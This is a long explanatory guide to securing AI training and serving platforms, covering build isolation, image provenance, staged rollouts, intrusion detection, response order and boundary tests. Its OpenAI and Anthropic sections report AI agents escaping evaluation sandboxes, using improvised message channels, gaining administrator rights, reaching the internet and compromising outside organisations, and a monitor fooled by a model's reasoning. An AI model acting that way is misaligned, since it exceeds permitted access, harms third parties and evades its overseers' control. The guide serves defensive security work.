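Waiting a day works partly because other people install the new release first. In March, the first person to raise the alarm was a researcher whose computer malfunctioned after he loaded the package, and better-written malware might have lasted longer. But security companies also scan new packages without waiting for customers to install them, and reports from trusted reporters automatically triggered telnyx's quarantine. A day's wait gives these checks time to work on a popular package, but it gives much less assurance for an obscure one that few people examine.

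### Keeping cluster credentials out of the build system

An isolated build runs on a new machine that can reach only the package mirror. The operator deletes the machine afterwards, so nothing carries over to the next build. This matters because attackers planted malicious files in shared build caches in the spring of 2026, according to Wiz. They also took short-lived credentials from the memory of build machines, so a short lifetime doesn't protect a credential from other code running on the same machine.

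Tests and scanners should run on a different machine from the step that publishes the result. Builds of unreviewed branches shouldn't receive any secrets, because the attacker in October collected credentials by running new workflows on branches of internal repositories.

The build system should be able to add images to the registry but have no access to the clusters. A controller inside each cluster can read a list of approved images and start them, but not upload any. If the example platform's build system had administrator credentials for both clusters, an attacker who broke into it would get 200 nodes and the second cluster at once. Without those credentials, the attacker would first have to get a malicious image approved.

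Approval by two accounts doesn't guarantee approval by two people, as the October attack showed. Each approver should have to touch a physical security key for every release. The operator should also keep the final check in the cluster, because an attacker who controls the source-code account can switch off any rule stored in that account. Trusted Publishing doesn't always stop a compromised developer account from publishing a malicious package, although the Mozilla.ai post claims it does. LiteLLM used Trusted Publishing in October, and the attacker changed what the trusted workflow built.

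### Checking provenance before a pod starts

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard for trustworthy builds. At its first build level, every build produces provenance, a record of how the software was built. At the second, a hosted build service signs that record. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the build steps.

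Sigstore provides open-source tools for signing software and checking the signatures. Its "keyless" method records the signature in a public log and gives the build workflow a certificate that lasts only minutes, so there is no permanent signing key to steal. LiteLLM (2026) replaced its signing key after the October attack and switched to this method in November.

A cluster can check provenance in four steps:

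1. The request for a pod names the image by its digest, a hash of the image's contents.
2. Admission control looks up the provenance for that digest and verifies the signature.
3. It compares the build service, source repository and branch with a list of permitted values.
4. It rejects the pod if anything is missing or different.

Many systems stop after the second step, which would have accepted LiteLLM's October image because the real pipeline had signed it. The third step could have caught it if a rule required the real repository's exact name and the signed provenance named the lookalike repository, as Help Net Security reports the image's build records did. An attacker with owner rights could instead have put the malicious code in the real repository. The provenance would then have been correct, and only a code review could have found the problem.

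Using a digest also removes the risk from changeable tags. LiteLLM had made its version tags permanent after March, but `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` are designed to point to the newest release, and all three delivered the malicious image.

Serving nodes should accept only images that the organisation built from its reviewed release branch. For experiments, the platform can accept any image from its own build system, because the experiments' narrow permissions limit the harm. If the service that checks images fails, the cluster should refuse new images but keep starting those whose digests it has already verified, so that crashed pods can restart during the outage.

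### Model files that run code

Many older PyTorch model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads the file. A platform that loads such a file from the internet lets a stranger run code, possibly on every node of a serving fleet.

The safetensors format avoids this because its files contain only a short header, which lists the name, type and shape of each block of numbers, and the numbers themselves, so there is no code to run. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has also restricted what pickle files can contain by default. This is a useful second barrier, but researchers found a way around the same restriction in earlier versions. It is safer to convert old files once, on a disposable machine without credentials or network access, and let only the converted files into shared storage.

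Some models come with their own Python code, which Hugging Face's Transformers library runs if the user sets `trust_remote_code`. Storing the model's weights in the safetensors format doesn't make that code safe, so it needs the same review as any other dependency.

A safe format also doesn't show whether someone has altered the weights. The release job should sign a hash of each file, and serving nodes should check it before loading the file. Hashing a one-terabyte model at two gigabytes per second takes just over eight minutes, or about two minutes if four nodes each check a quarter of the model.

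### A staged rollout on 40 serving nodes

Suppose the example platform updates its 40 serving nodes in four stages:

| Time since start | Nodes updated so far | Share of serving nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 10% |
| 4 hours | 12 | 30% |
| 6 hours | 40 | 100% |

If the team discovers a bad update and stops the rollout after five hours, 12 nodes will have run it, compared with all 40 if discovery takes 24 hours. Exposure depends on which stages began before discovery, so a team that needs 24 hours to notice a problem would have to delay the final stage by more than 18 hours to limit exposure to 12 nodes.

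Staging also reduces the total time that nodes spend running the bad update. If discovery takes five hours, the total is 22 node-hours, compared with 200 if all 40 nodes had updated at once. If discovery takes 24 hours, the total is 754 node-hours instead of 960, so the reduction falls from 89% to 21%.

A new node agent can go to a single node first, but serving software for a model that spans four nodes should start on all four, because the parts of one running model need matching versions. The platform makes ten serving releases a day, but only four six-hour rollouts fit into a day if they run one after another. Overlapping rollouts make it hard to tell which update caused a fault, so it is usually better to bundle the ten changes into three or four releases.

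During each stage, the team compares updated nodes with old ones on more than error rates, because an update can do harm without making requests fail. LiteLLM describes two releases in July 2026 that broke prompt caching for one coding tool on one cloud service. Requests still succeeded and the answers were correct, but for customers who reported the problem, cache hits fell from about 90% to 25–45% and daily spending rose two to three times. The problem wasn't fixed until the sixth day. Comparing cost per request could have revealed it on the first node that served the affected traffic.

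Some faults appear only in unusual conditions. A September release of LiteLLM ran out of memory when a model provider kept failing while a database was also unreachable. Four rollout stages without such failures would not have exposed the fault, so the first stage should include deliberate failures, such as disconnecting a database from a test instance.

### When the first node can reach everything

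The figures above count only the nodes that install an update, but malicious code can also use credentials it finds on the first node to reach others. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the March malware tried to start privileged pods on every node of a Kubernetes cluster. Installing it on one node first would have given little protection in a cluster that allowed such pods.

On the example platform, the storage agent's account could originally create privileged pods on all 200 nodes. The table compares that setup with one where each serving node's credentials give no access to other nodes.

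| Discovery after | Nodes exposed with the original credentials | Nodes exposed with narrow credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 200 | 1 |
| 5 hours | 200 | 12 |
| 24 hours | 200 | 40 |

If the credentials keep their original permissions, an attacker could also use the management tool's credential to take over the second cluster. Cutting permissions therefore has to come before staging updates. Until permissions are cut, responding faster to a bad update won't help much, because software can create 200 pods in minutes.

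By the same reasoning, software with broad rights, such as the management tool or a node agent, should have longer rollout stages than a program that can reach only its own files.

### Going back to the previous version

Rollback is quickest when nodes still have the previous image and the deployment tool can select it by digest. Teams should practise rolling back, because a new release may have left a database or files in a format that the old version can't read.

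After a malicious update, the affected nodes need a clean rebuild, and every credential they held needs replacing. Rollback isn't enough. October's malware ran whenever Python started, so even reinstalling LiteLLM with pip could have started it again.

### Testing changes for large training jobs

It is hard to update a large training job one node at a time, because its GPUs exchange results at every step and need the same software. A staged rollout therefore has to update whole jobs, starting with small ones and moving to larger ones.

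Reflection followed this pattern when it checked dependency updates against known outputs and tested Beam's final configuration at reduced scale before pretraining. Beam's later reinforcement learning phase ran across about 10,500 GPUs, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, so a mistake there could have been even more expensive.

On the example platform, a two-hour test on eight nodes uses 128 GPU-hours, while a fault that shows up one hour into a run on all 150 training nodes wastes 1,200. The test should load a real checkpoint, save a new one and recover from a failed node. The large job should then use exactly the digest that passed, and so should any fixes engineers add during the run. Tests of numerical results won't catch stolen credentials, so the eight-node test is also a good place to look for network connections the previous version didn't make.

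### When waiting is the greater danger

Every delay also leaves known flaws open for longer. In March 2026, LiteLLM advised users to avoid the malware by staying on version 1.82.6 or earlier, but version 1.82.6 had a flaw that let attackers insert commands into database queries. AhnLab's *LiteLLM Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-42208)* lists the flaw as present from version 1.81.16 and fixed in 1.83.7, and Wiz reports that attackers exploited it in the first half of the year. *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, describes other flaws that LiteLLM fixed in version 1.83.0. A team that pinned version 1.82.6 in March and never updated it avoided the malware but remained open to these attacks. Every pinned version therefore needs a review date.

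A rough calculation can help a team decide whether to wait before installing an update. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance per hour of exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing service. Over a 24-hour wait, the chance is about 21%. If the chance that the new version is malicious is one in a thousand, and both outcomes would do similar damage, the team should install it now. If only administrators can reach the flaw and the hourly chance is 0.001%, the wait adds a risk of about 0.024%, and waiting is safer. These chances are guesses, but the two cases are so far apart that large errors would not change the answer.

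A simple rule is to use an emergency path when all three of these conditions hold:

- Attackers are exploiting the flaw, or a working attack is public.
- An outsider or another tenant can reach the vulnerable component.
- No temporary measure can close the route within an hour. Blocking a port is often enough, as it was for Ray's missing authentication.

On the emergency path, the team skips the waiting period and starts the stages closer together, for example at 0, 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The normal six-hour rollout leaves the 40 serving nodes unpatched for a total of 206 node-hours, and the short one for about 33. But with the short rollout, a bad update that takes more than an hour to discover reaches all 40 nodes. The team should still keep the provenance check, the second person's approval and the first stage, because together they take only minutes.

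An exception that lets a security fix skip the waiting period should cover only that version and its hash. If a team exempts the whole package, a malicious version that an attacker publishes shortly after the fix can skip the waiting period too. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the period for security fixes by default.

The team should set up and practise the emergency path before needing it. Otherwise, people under pressure will loosen the normal rules, as LiteLLM did in the week of the October attack. If someone has to loosen a release rule, the old setting should return automatically after a day.

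## Detecting an intrusion and shutting it in

When a stolen credential or a malicious update gets past a platform's boundaries, the damage depends on how soon someone can notice and stop it. To notice it, people need records that the intruder can't alter, and to stop it, they need to know in advance what they are allowed to shut down.

### The records to keep

Five kinds of record cover most of what an intruder does on an AI platform.

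| Record | What to keep | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Control-plane audit | Every request to the API server, with its sender, object and outcome, including refusals | An account reading secrets or starting pods for the first time |
| Identity use | Logins, token requests and uses of cloud roles, with the source address | A credential in use from a new place |
| Job submission | Who submitted each job, its image digest, service account and nodes | Work that no researcher submitted |
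| Egress | Source, destination and volume of each connection out of a zone | Data leaving, or a channel for outside commands |
| GPU use | Load and memory on each GPU, measured independently of the job's framework | Hidden work on a GPU that should be idle |

Kubernetes writes no audit log until an administrator supplies a policy that lists what to record, although many managed clusters come with a policy already set. For secrets, the policy should record who requested which secret but leave out the response, because logging it would copy the secret into the log.

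These records don't show what happens inside a container. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, points out that an intruder's commands in a hijacked worker may appear under the worker's legitimate account. A sensor on the node can record which program started which, including when a file-processing program opens a command line.

Nodes should send their logs elsewhere immediately, before an intruder can delete them. The monitoring tool's credentials need to be kept where the cluster can't read them, because such credentials were among the secrets OpenAI's agents read in July 2026. Andromeda, a provider of GPU clusters, checks whether metrics and logs are still arriving. If a node stops sending them, it may have a fault, or an intruder may have turned off its monitoring software.

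Six months is a safer minimum for keeping logs than 30 days. OpenAI traced its agents' first unexpected file in a shared package service to 20 April 2026, 90 days before the alert that led to the full investigation. If it had deleted logs after 30 days, it would have lost the first two months of that history.

### Telling an intruder from a researcher

Research jobs routinely install packages, open thousands of connections and crash. Elastic advises silencing alerts from noisy steps based on which program started them and what the machine is for, without exempting a whole tool or agent. Alerts should stay on for a few outcomes that matter whoever causes them, such as someone collecting credentials or using them unusually.

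| Ordinary research work | Worth an alert |
|---|---|
| An experiment starts a shell and installs packages | A worker that only parses datasets starts a shell or a download tool |
| A training job connects to all its own workers | A job tries many addresses outside its own group |
| A framework lists its own pods | A service account lists secrets across the cluster or requests another account's token |
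| A job uses its cloud role from the cluster | The same role appears at an address outside the organisation |
| A job downloads a large dataset | A new program packs data and contacts an unfamiliar destination |

Elastic built its list from public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion and gives no false-alarm rates. Defenders should test each rule against a month of their own logs before letting it page on-call staff.

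A rule that fires on 2% of harmless jobs produces six false alarms a day on the example platform, which launches 300 jobs a day. If two such rules were independent, both would fire on the same harmless job about once in eight days. In practice they often fire together, for instance when a team adopts a new framework, so the combined rate also needs measuring.

According to SANS, which trains security staff, the early probes against Hugging Face were each too minor to escalate. A system that adds up each identity's alerts over several hours can catch a series of such probes. SANS also recommends decoys, such as fake credentials and package registries. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake administrator key, so a single use justifies waking someone.

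A destination's reputation is a poor signal of malicious traffic. noze reports that the Hugging Face intruder sent commands and data through ordinary public services, and that a plain search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets because the intruder had encoded them. Monitoring traffic volume helps detect bulk theft, and Hugging Face has described an alert for unusual spikes on its own network, but a channel that carries only short commands wouldn't trigger it. Alerting on every destination outside an approved list would catch both bulk theft and short commands, provided the list doesn't include public services an intruder could use.

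### Alerts that wake someone

Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the intrusion, but its system didn't raise the alert's severity as it should have. Even an alert that correctly connects every signal does nothing to stop an intruder while it waits in a queue. According to noze's timeline, the intruder took control of a node at 19:53 UTC on Saturday 11 July. An alert raised then and read at nine on Monday morning would have waited 37 hours, and the intruder needed less than three hours to reach several clusters.

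A serious alert, such as one for an unexpected privileged pod, should page someone at any hour. If nobody acknowledges it within ten minutes, the system should page a second person. If that person doesn't respond either, the system should automatically cut off the affected zone's outbound traffic. The security team can test this process by raising a harmless alert on a weekend and timing the response.

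### Who may stop a job

The on-call responder needs authority agreed in advance. On the example platform, the responder could pause any training job, cut any zone's egress and isolate any training node without asking the owner. Restarting a job would need both its owner and someone from security, because a hasty restart can undo the whole response.

Serving needs a different limit because stopping it cuts off customers. The responder might be allowed to isolate up to four of the 40 serving nodes without approval, but need a named manager's agreement to isolate more. That manager needs a deputy so that the response isn't delayed when the manager is asleep.

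### The order of response

Once someone has paused the suspect job, the remaining steps follow in this order:

1. Cut egress at the zone's exit. One rule stops data from leaving and commands from arriving on all the zone's nodes, and most training jobs can continue. The rule belongs on a switch or firewall that the intruder can't change.
2. Isolate the affected nodes. Cordoning a node in Kubernetes or draining it in Slurm only keeps new work away while existing jobs continue, so the network has to cut it off as well. The machine should stay on, because its memory is evidence.
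3. Revoke credentials from the most powerful down, starting with whatever can issue others. Cutting egress doesn't disable copies that the intruder has already taken elsewhere.
4. Preserve evidence. Copy memory, disks, logs and the list of running pods to storage outside the cluster before anyone deletes a pod or reinstalls a node.
5. Rebuild the affected machines from trusted images instead of cleaning them.
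6. Restart one workload at a time, beginning with small ones.

Investigators can use preserved evidence to answer questions that nobody had thought of when it was saved. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response, which helped show that both companies were investigating the same intrusion.

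Responders also need a way to analyze this much evidence. Hugging Face first gave its logs to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A response plan should name such a model and reserve machines for it outside the cluster under investigation. Someone still has to check the model's conclusions because, according to SANS, the intruder's records contained large amounts of misleading material.

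Cleaning a machine fails when responders miss something. In July 2026, signing-key material from earlier agent activity remained in OpenAI's package service, and agents in a later run used it to regain administrator access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked, along with immutable infrastructure, in which operators replace machines instead of modifying them.

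Before restarting a workload, operators should close its route into other systems, replace its credentials and check that its monitoring works. They should also try the closed route to confirm that it is blocked.

### What each step costs a training run

Suppose one run uses all 1,200 training GPUs on the example platform and saves a checkpoint every hour. Stopping it at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, and restarting it takes another 20 minutes.

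| Step | Effect on the run | Cost in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for a 30-minute investigation | Lost work, waiting and restart | 1,600 |
| Cut egress | None, if the run needs nothing outside | 0 |
| Isolate one node | Lost work and restart on a spare node | 1,000 |
| Revoke the run's credentials | A crash, unless new ones arrive first | 0 to 1,000 |
| Keep one node as evidence for a week | One spare node out of use | 1,344 |
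| Rebuild all 150 nodes in three hours | Waiting | 3,600 |
| Hold the restart for two weeks | Waiting | 403,200 |

Steps taken during the same stop share the lost work and the restart, so a real response causes less disruption than the sum of the rows. The operator can count on blocking egress without disrupting jobs only if they have tested it. For example, a job that sends monitoring traces to an outside company should keep training when that connection fails.

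One false alarm a week, with a 30-minute pause each time, would use about 0.8% of the training GPUs' capacity. That loss is small enough for a responder to pause training first and investigate afterwards. Isolating a node also requires a spare to take over its work, and two spare nodes add 1.3% to the size of the training fleet.

Saving a checkpoint every ten minutes cuts the average work lost per stop from 600 GPU-hours to 100. If each save halts training for 30 seconds, the extra saves use 1,200 GPU-hours a day, so the shorter interval saves GPU time overall only if training stops three or more times a day. Beam's pretraining stopped nearly five times a day without any attack. Checkpoints don't reduce waiting, which accounts for almost all the GPU-hours lost in a long pause.

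A checkpoint also has to be trustworthy. If an intruder was able to alter the training job for 13 hours before detection, operators should restart the run from a checkpoint saved before the break-in, which discards 15,600 GPU-hours of work. Hashes stored outside the cluster show whether anyone has changed an older checkpoint, but they can't show whether a checkpoint written by the compromised job is safe. Operators should therefore keep some old checkpoints. Keeping one a day for 30 days would take 231 terabytes for a model of Beam's size.

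### How OpenAI responded in June and July 2026

During cybersecurity evaluations and some earlier training runs, OpenAI's agents used a shared package service to exchange messages, reach the internet and take over other systems. OpenAI had several chances to stop this before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages through improvised channels, including a message board, and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the July response weren't aware of the message board or its significance. Research teams' observations need to reach the on-call responder by the same route as alerts from security tools.

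On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for machines that accept connections. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights on the package service the previous evening and kept them for more than a week.

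The technical report doesn't explain the advice. One likely reason is that a cybersecurity evaluation produces attack-like traffic by design, so responders can easily dismiss an alert as part of the test. They need to ask whether the traffic stays inside the test's boundary, and in this case they already knew it didn't.

The agents' activity made the service unavailable late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found unauthorised accounts, plugins and configuration changes, which amounted to an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt copy was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, about five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

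OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again through the same service. The response had been quick and had followed most of the right steps. It had closed the known flaws, but the service could still fetch things from outside for the workloads. A mirror with only approved packages and no outside connection would have removed that route, whatever flaws remained. Testing the rebuilt boundary before restarting the evaluations might also have revealed the problem.

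The intrusion at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its report that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, monitoring flagged unusual use of the package service's identities. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. By then, agents controlled a machine and had administrator rights on a research cluster. Over the following hours, responders shut down six pods that agents had created and disabled 311 package service repositories that agents had used for messages. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely and required every workload in that environment to run in a virtual machine, at first with no outbound access. It later removed the package service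 from the environment.

Containment took longer than those first two days. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and stopped another checkpoint from the same family that was receiving little traffic. If job-submission records named the model checkpoint each job loads, responders could find every copy with one search.

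### What OpenAI changed in August

OpenAI set out stricter requirements on 18 August. Untrusted code, model-written code and software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output all need stronger sandboxes. According to the technical report, high-risk workloads must run in virtual machines behind separate layers of network control at the sandbox and the cluster. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, but hasn't said how many of either.

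OpenAI's new monitoring covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July intrusion. Lightweight detectors check every token, and more compute-intensive automated investigators examine whatever they flag. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

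Under the new rule, a responder who is unsure whether a run needs to stop has to pause it. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible but weak evidence of how well the monitoring will detect future intrusions, because OpenAI tested it on an incident it had already used to improve its detection methods.

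Right after the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was part of the same effort. OpenAI then restarted work gradually. It restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a significant number of research workloads had not yet met the new standard.

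The intrusion was only one reason for the pause. On 7 August, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

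The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the company restarted it on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### Whether people can respond in time

The times in OpenAI's report make it possible to compare the responders' speed with the intruders'.

| Interval | Length |
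|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June until OpenAI took the package service offline | 8 days |
| Alert of 19 July until OpenAI began stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| The same alert until agents controlled a node | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| Control of that node until agents created a privileged pod in the cluster | 36 minutes |
| First code on a Hugging Face worker until control of several clusters | Under 13 hours |
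| Page to pause under OpenAI's new rule | At most 30 minutes |

If responders had followed the new rule on 19 July, they would have paused the runs by 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before agents began reading OpenAI's stored secrets and more than three hours before the agents controlled the node. The same rule would have left plenty of time at Hugging Face if an alert on the first worker had paged someone.

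The calculation depends on responders knowing which run to stop and having a tool to stop it. It also applies better to agents than to human intruders, because pausing an evaluation stops the agents inside it, while an outsider with stolen credentials can continue from elsewhere until someone revokes those credentials.

People are too slow for the last step. OpenAI's targets allow up to an hour for detection and decision combined, but agents needed only 36 minutes to go from one node to a privileged pod in the cluster. At that stage the platform has to act without waiting for a person, by rejecting privileged pods at admission and isolating any node where someone uses a decoy credential.

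An intruder who learns what triggers automatic isolation could use it to stop training. On the example platform, a sensible limit would be to isolate at most two nodes an hour without human approval. The platform has two spare nodes, so a training run could restart with its full 150 nodes.

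## Testing the boundaries and judging whether they suffice

A diagram of a cluster shows its intended boundaries, but the settings in force at the time determine whether a job can cross them. The only way to find out is to run a job that tries to cross them.

### Anthropic's open internet connection

In 2026, Anthropic tested its Claude models' hacking ability in environments built by the security company Irregular. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, and the prompts told the models so, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes the open connection, which neither company knew about, to a misunderstanding between them.

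Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own agents' escape, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's records for months.

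On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which occurred in a single run in January. The first review had covered only runs in which staff believed a model could have had internet access, so it relied on part of the assumption it was meant to check. Staff found the omitted runs in August while assembling records for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incident as serious.

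Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six at issue. Trying to open an outside connection from the same environment could have revealed the fault before the first run.

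### Five tests and their pass marks

The pass marks below are suggestions for the example platform, based on its layout and on the speed of the 2026 intrusions. The platform team should set its own marks before testing, because it may be tempted to relax a mark after missing it.

The first test assumes that an attacker already controls an ordinary job. A tester gets a command line inside a job started from a normal template, with only that job's permissions, and has two days to record every identity, secret, node and data store they can reach. To prove access, the tester reads marker files planted by the security team rather than real data. The platform passes if everything the tester reaches is on the reachability map and none of it belongs to another tenant. The second condition is needed because an accurate map can still include far too much access.

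In a second round, an administrator gives the tester full control of the job's node to simulate an attack through an undiscovered kernel flaw. The tester should still be unable to get beyond the job's own zone.

A few failed escape attempts are weak evidence that the boundaries hold. If testers try to break out of 20 randomly chosen jobs and fail each time, up to 14% of jobs could still have an open path, at 95% confidence. An attacker will also look for the weakest job instead of choosing one at random. AI agents can make many more attempts than a human tester. Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. It asks that the test be closely supervised and run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

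The second test checks that blocked network paths stay blocked. Every five minutes, each of the platform's seven zones runs a small program that tries to connect to ten places it shouldn't be able to reach: the other six zones, the internet, the cloud metadata service, the management network and the second cluster. That makes 20,160 attempts a day. Each round also includes a connection that should work, because a broken program would otherwise look like a perfect boundary. The platform passes if no forbidden connection succeeds and no results are missing. Any forbidden connection that succeeds should page someone.

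These probes need to use the same network settings as ordinary jobs and move from node to node. They will then detect a zone-wide fault within about five minutes, but could take up to 3 hours and 20 minutes to detect a missing rule on one of the 40 serving nodes. Sandboxes for untrusted code need their own check at startup. Anthropic's new practices require partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to allow only one outside connection, to the model's own API.

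The monitoring system should use network records to assess these results and ignore what a model reports about its surroundings. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the incident Anthropic considered most worrying, because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck recommends that operators block traffic by default and log every outbound connection an agent attempts.

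In the third test, the tester tries to deploy three harmless images: one without a signature, one that the real build system built from the wrong repository and signed, and one swapped in under an approved tag. The tester submits each image in all seven zones, both directly and through the software that launches jobs, for 42 attempts. The cluster should refuse all of them before a container starts, while a correctly signed image should still run. The tester then repeats one attempt with the signature-checking service switched off, and the cluster should refuse that too.

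The fourth test measures how long a full credential revocation takes. The team replaces every credential that one zone holds, along with the key that signs service-account tokens. A tester keeps copies of the old credentials and presents them to every service once a minute. The time runs from the order to revoke until every service rejects all the old credentials. A reasonable limit is four hours, because access gained with a stolen pod token can last almost two hours and staff need some time to act. Legitimate jobs should be running on new credentials by then. The first rehearsal should be during planned maintenance, since mistakes may stop jobs.

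In the fifth test, the on-call responder is paged without warning on a weekend and has to isolate a node. Within 20 minutes of the page, the node should lose every connection except the one for collecting evidence. OpenAI's agents needed 36 minutes to get from a node to a privileged pod, so a slower response could come too late. The responder should also save the node's memory and restart the interrupted training run on a spare. If the rehearsal starts just after a checkpoint, the 20-minute restart uses 400 GPU-hours. Four rehearsals a year would use 80 minutes of the training fleet's time.

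### An assessment of the example platform

A one-page assessment should give each result as a measurement, so that the next assessor can repeat it:

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of one data-processing worker for two days | Only the access its map predicts, and no other tenant's data | Its own input and output files | Pass |
| The same, with control of its node | No more than the zone's 10 nodes | 1 node | Pass |
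| 70 blocked paths, every five minutes for 30 days | No connections and no missing results | None in 604,800 attempts | Pass |
| Unapproved images | All refused, and a signed image starts | 42 of 42 refused, also with the checking service off | Pass |
| Full credential revocation | Old credentials refused everywhere within 4 hours | Main cluster: 1 hour 50 minutes. Second cluster: 71 hours | **Fail** |
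| Isolation of one node on a Saturday night | 20 minutes | 14 minutes | Pass |

The second cluster failed because someone still has to edit its list of trusted signing keys by hand. Reporting only that the platform passed five of six checks would hide this. The assessor can approve the main cluster for its current work, but should keep unreleased weights off the second one until it passes a retest. The permanent fix is to make the second cluster fetch the list automatically every hour. Until then, responders need to practise closing that cluster's API server to everyone except its administrators, and to time that as well.

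The page should also give the date, the name of whoever ran the tests and a list of what they left out. Here that list would include the company VPN, the build system and jobs that started in the other zones. A result applies only to the configuration tested, so the team should rerun the relevant test after a change to a role, a secret, an admission rule or a network rule.

### What the published standards ask for

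Standards help an assessor decide what to test and how strong an attacker to plan for. The best-known scale for AI comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs at level 1 to protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations at level 5. The report recommends keeping weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and hiring outside testers who imitate real attackers. The higher levels add isolated networks and physical limits on bandwidth. Irregular's summary of the report, which has the same title, counts 38 ways to attack and calls the benchmark for each level preliminary.

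RAND's security levels mainly concern theft of model weights. An intruder could still stop other tenants' jobs or read their data on a cluster that protects its weights well. A later RAND report extends the scale to the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, which are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. It describes levels of protection but does not prescribe them.

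*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into requirements. Its first revision, from May 2026, concentrates on work that organisations must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware purchases, so it isn't a complete checklist for settings that change every day. More standards are on the way. A July workshop held by NIST (2026) included talks on a RAND standard for level 3 and a framework from CAISI, the American government's AI standards centre.

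NIST's guidance for supercomputers divides a system by function into zones for access, management, computing and storage. This suits AI clusters fairly well, but it doesn't separate two tenants running jobs in the computing zone. On 27 July 2026, NIST published its draft for AI data centres, which builds on that guidance, and took comments until 25 September. The draft analyses threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations. It also responds to a call in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for standards for high-security data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

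In the meantime, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggests starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and recording where GPU networks and management networks need extra controls. NIST's supercomputing overlay starts from the less demanding controls for moderate-impact systems, so an assessor should ask which set a platform has used.

There are two common guides for securing Kubernetes itself. The American agencies NSA and CISA published version 1.2 of their hardening guidance in August 2022. It recommends containers without administrator rights, separated networks, strong authentication and audit logs. The Center for Internet Security publishes a more detailed benchmark, and an assessor needs the edition that matches the cluster's Kubernetes version. Free tools can check many of the benchmark's items automatically, but these scans check settings, so they don't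 replace the connection tests above.

AI companies also publish security commitments. Anthropic reported in an August post that its computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, that internal services must verify each other's identity, and that fewer people and programs have standing access to weights or customer data. OpenAI's August commitments include requirements for stronger sandboxes and network isolation. These commitments are the most specific to AI clusters, but companies can change them, and they rarely include figures outsiders could check.

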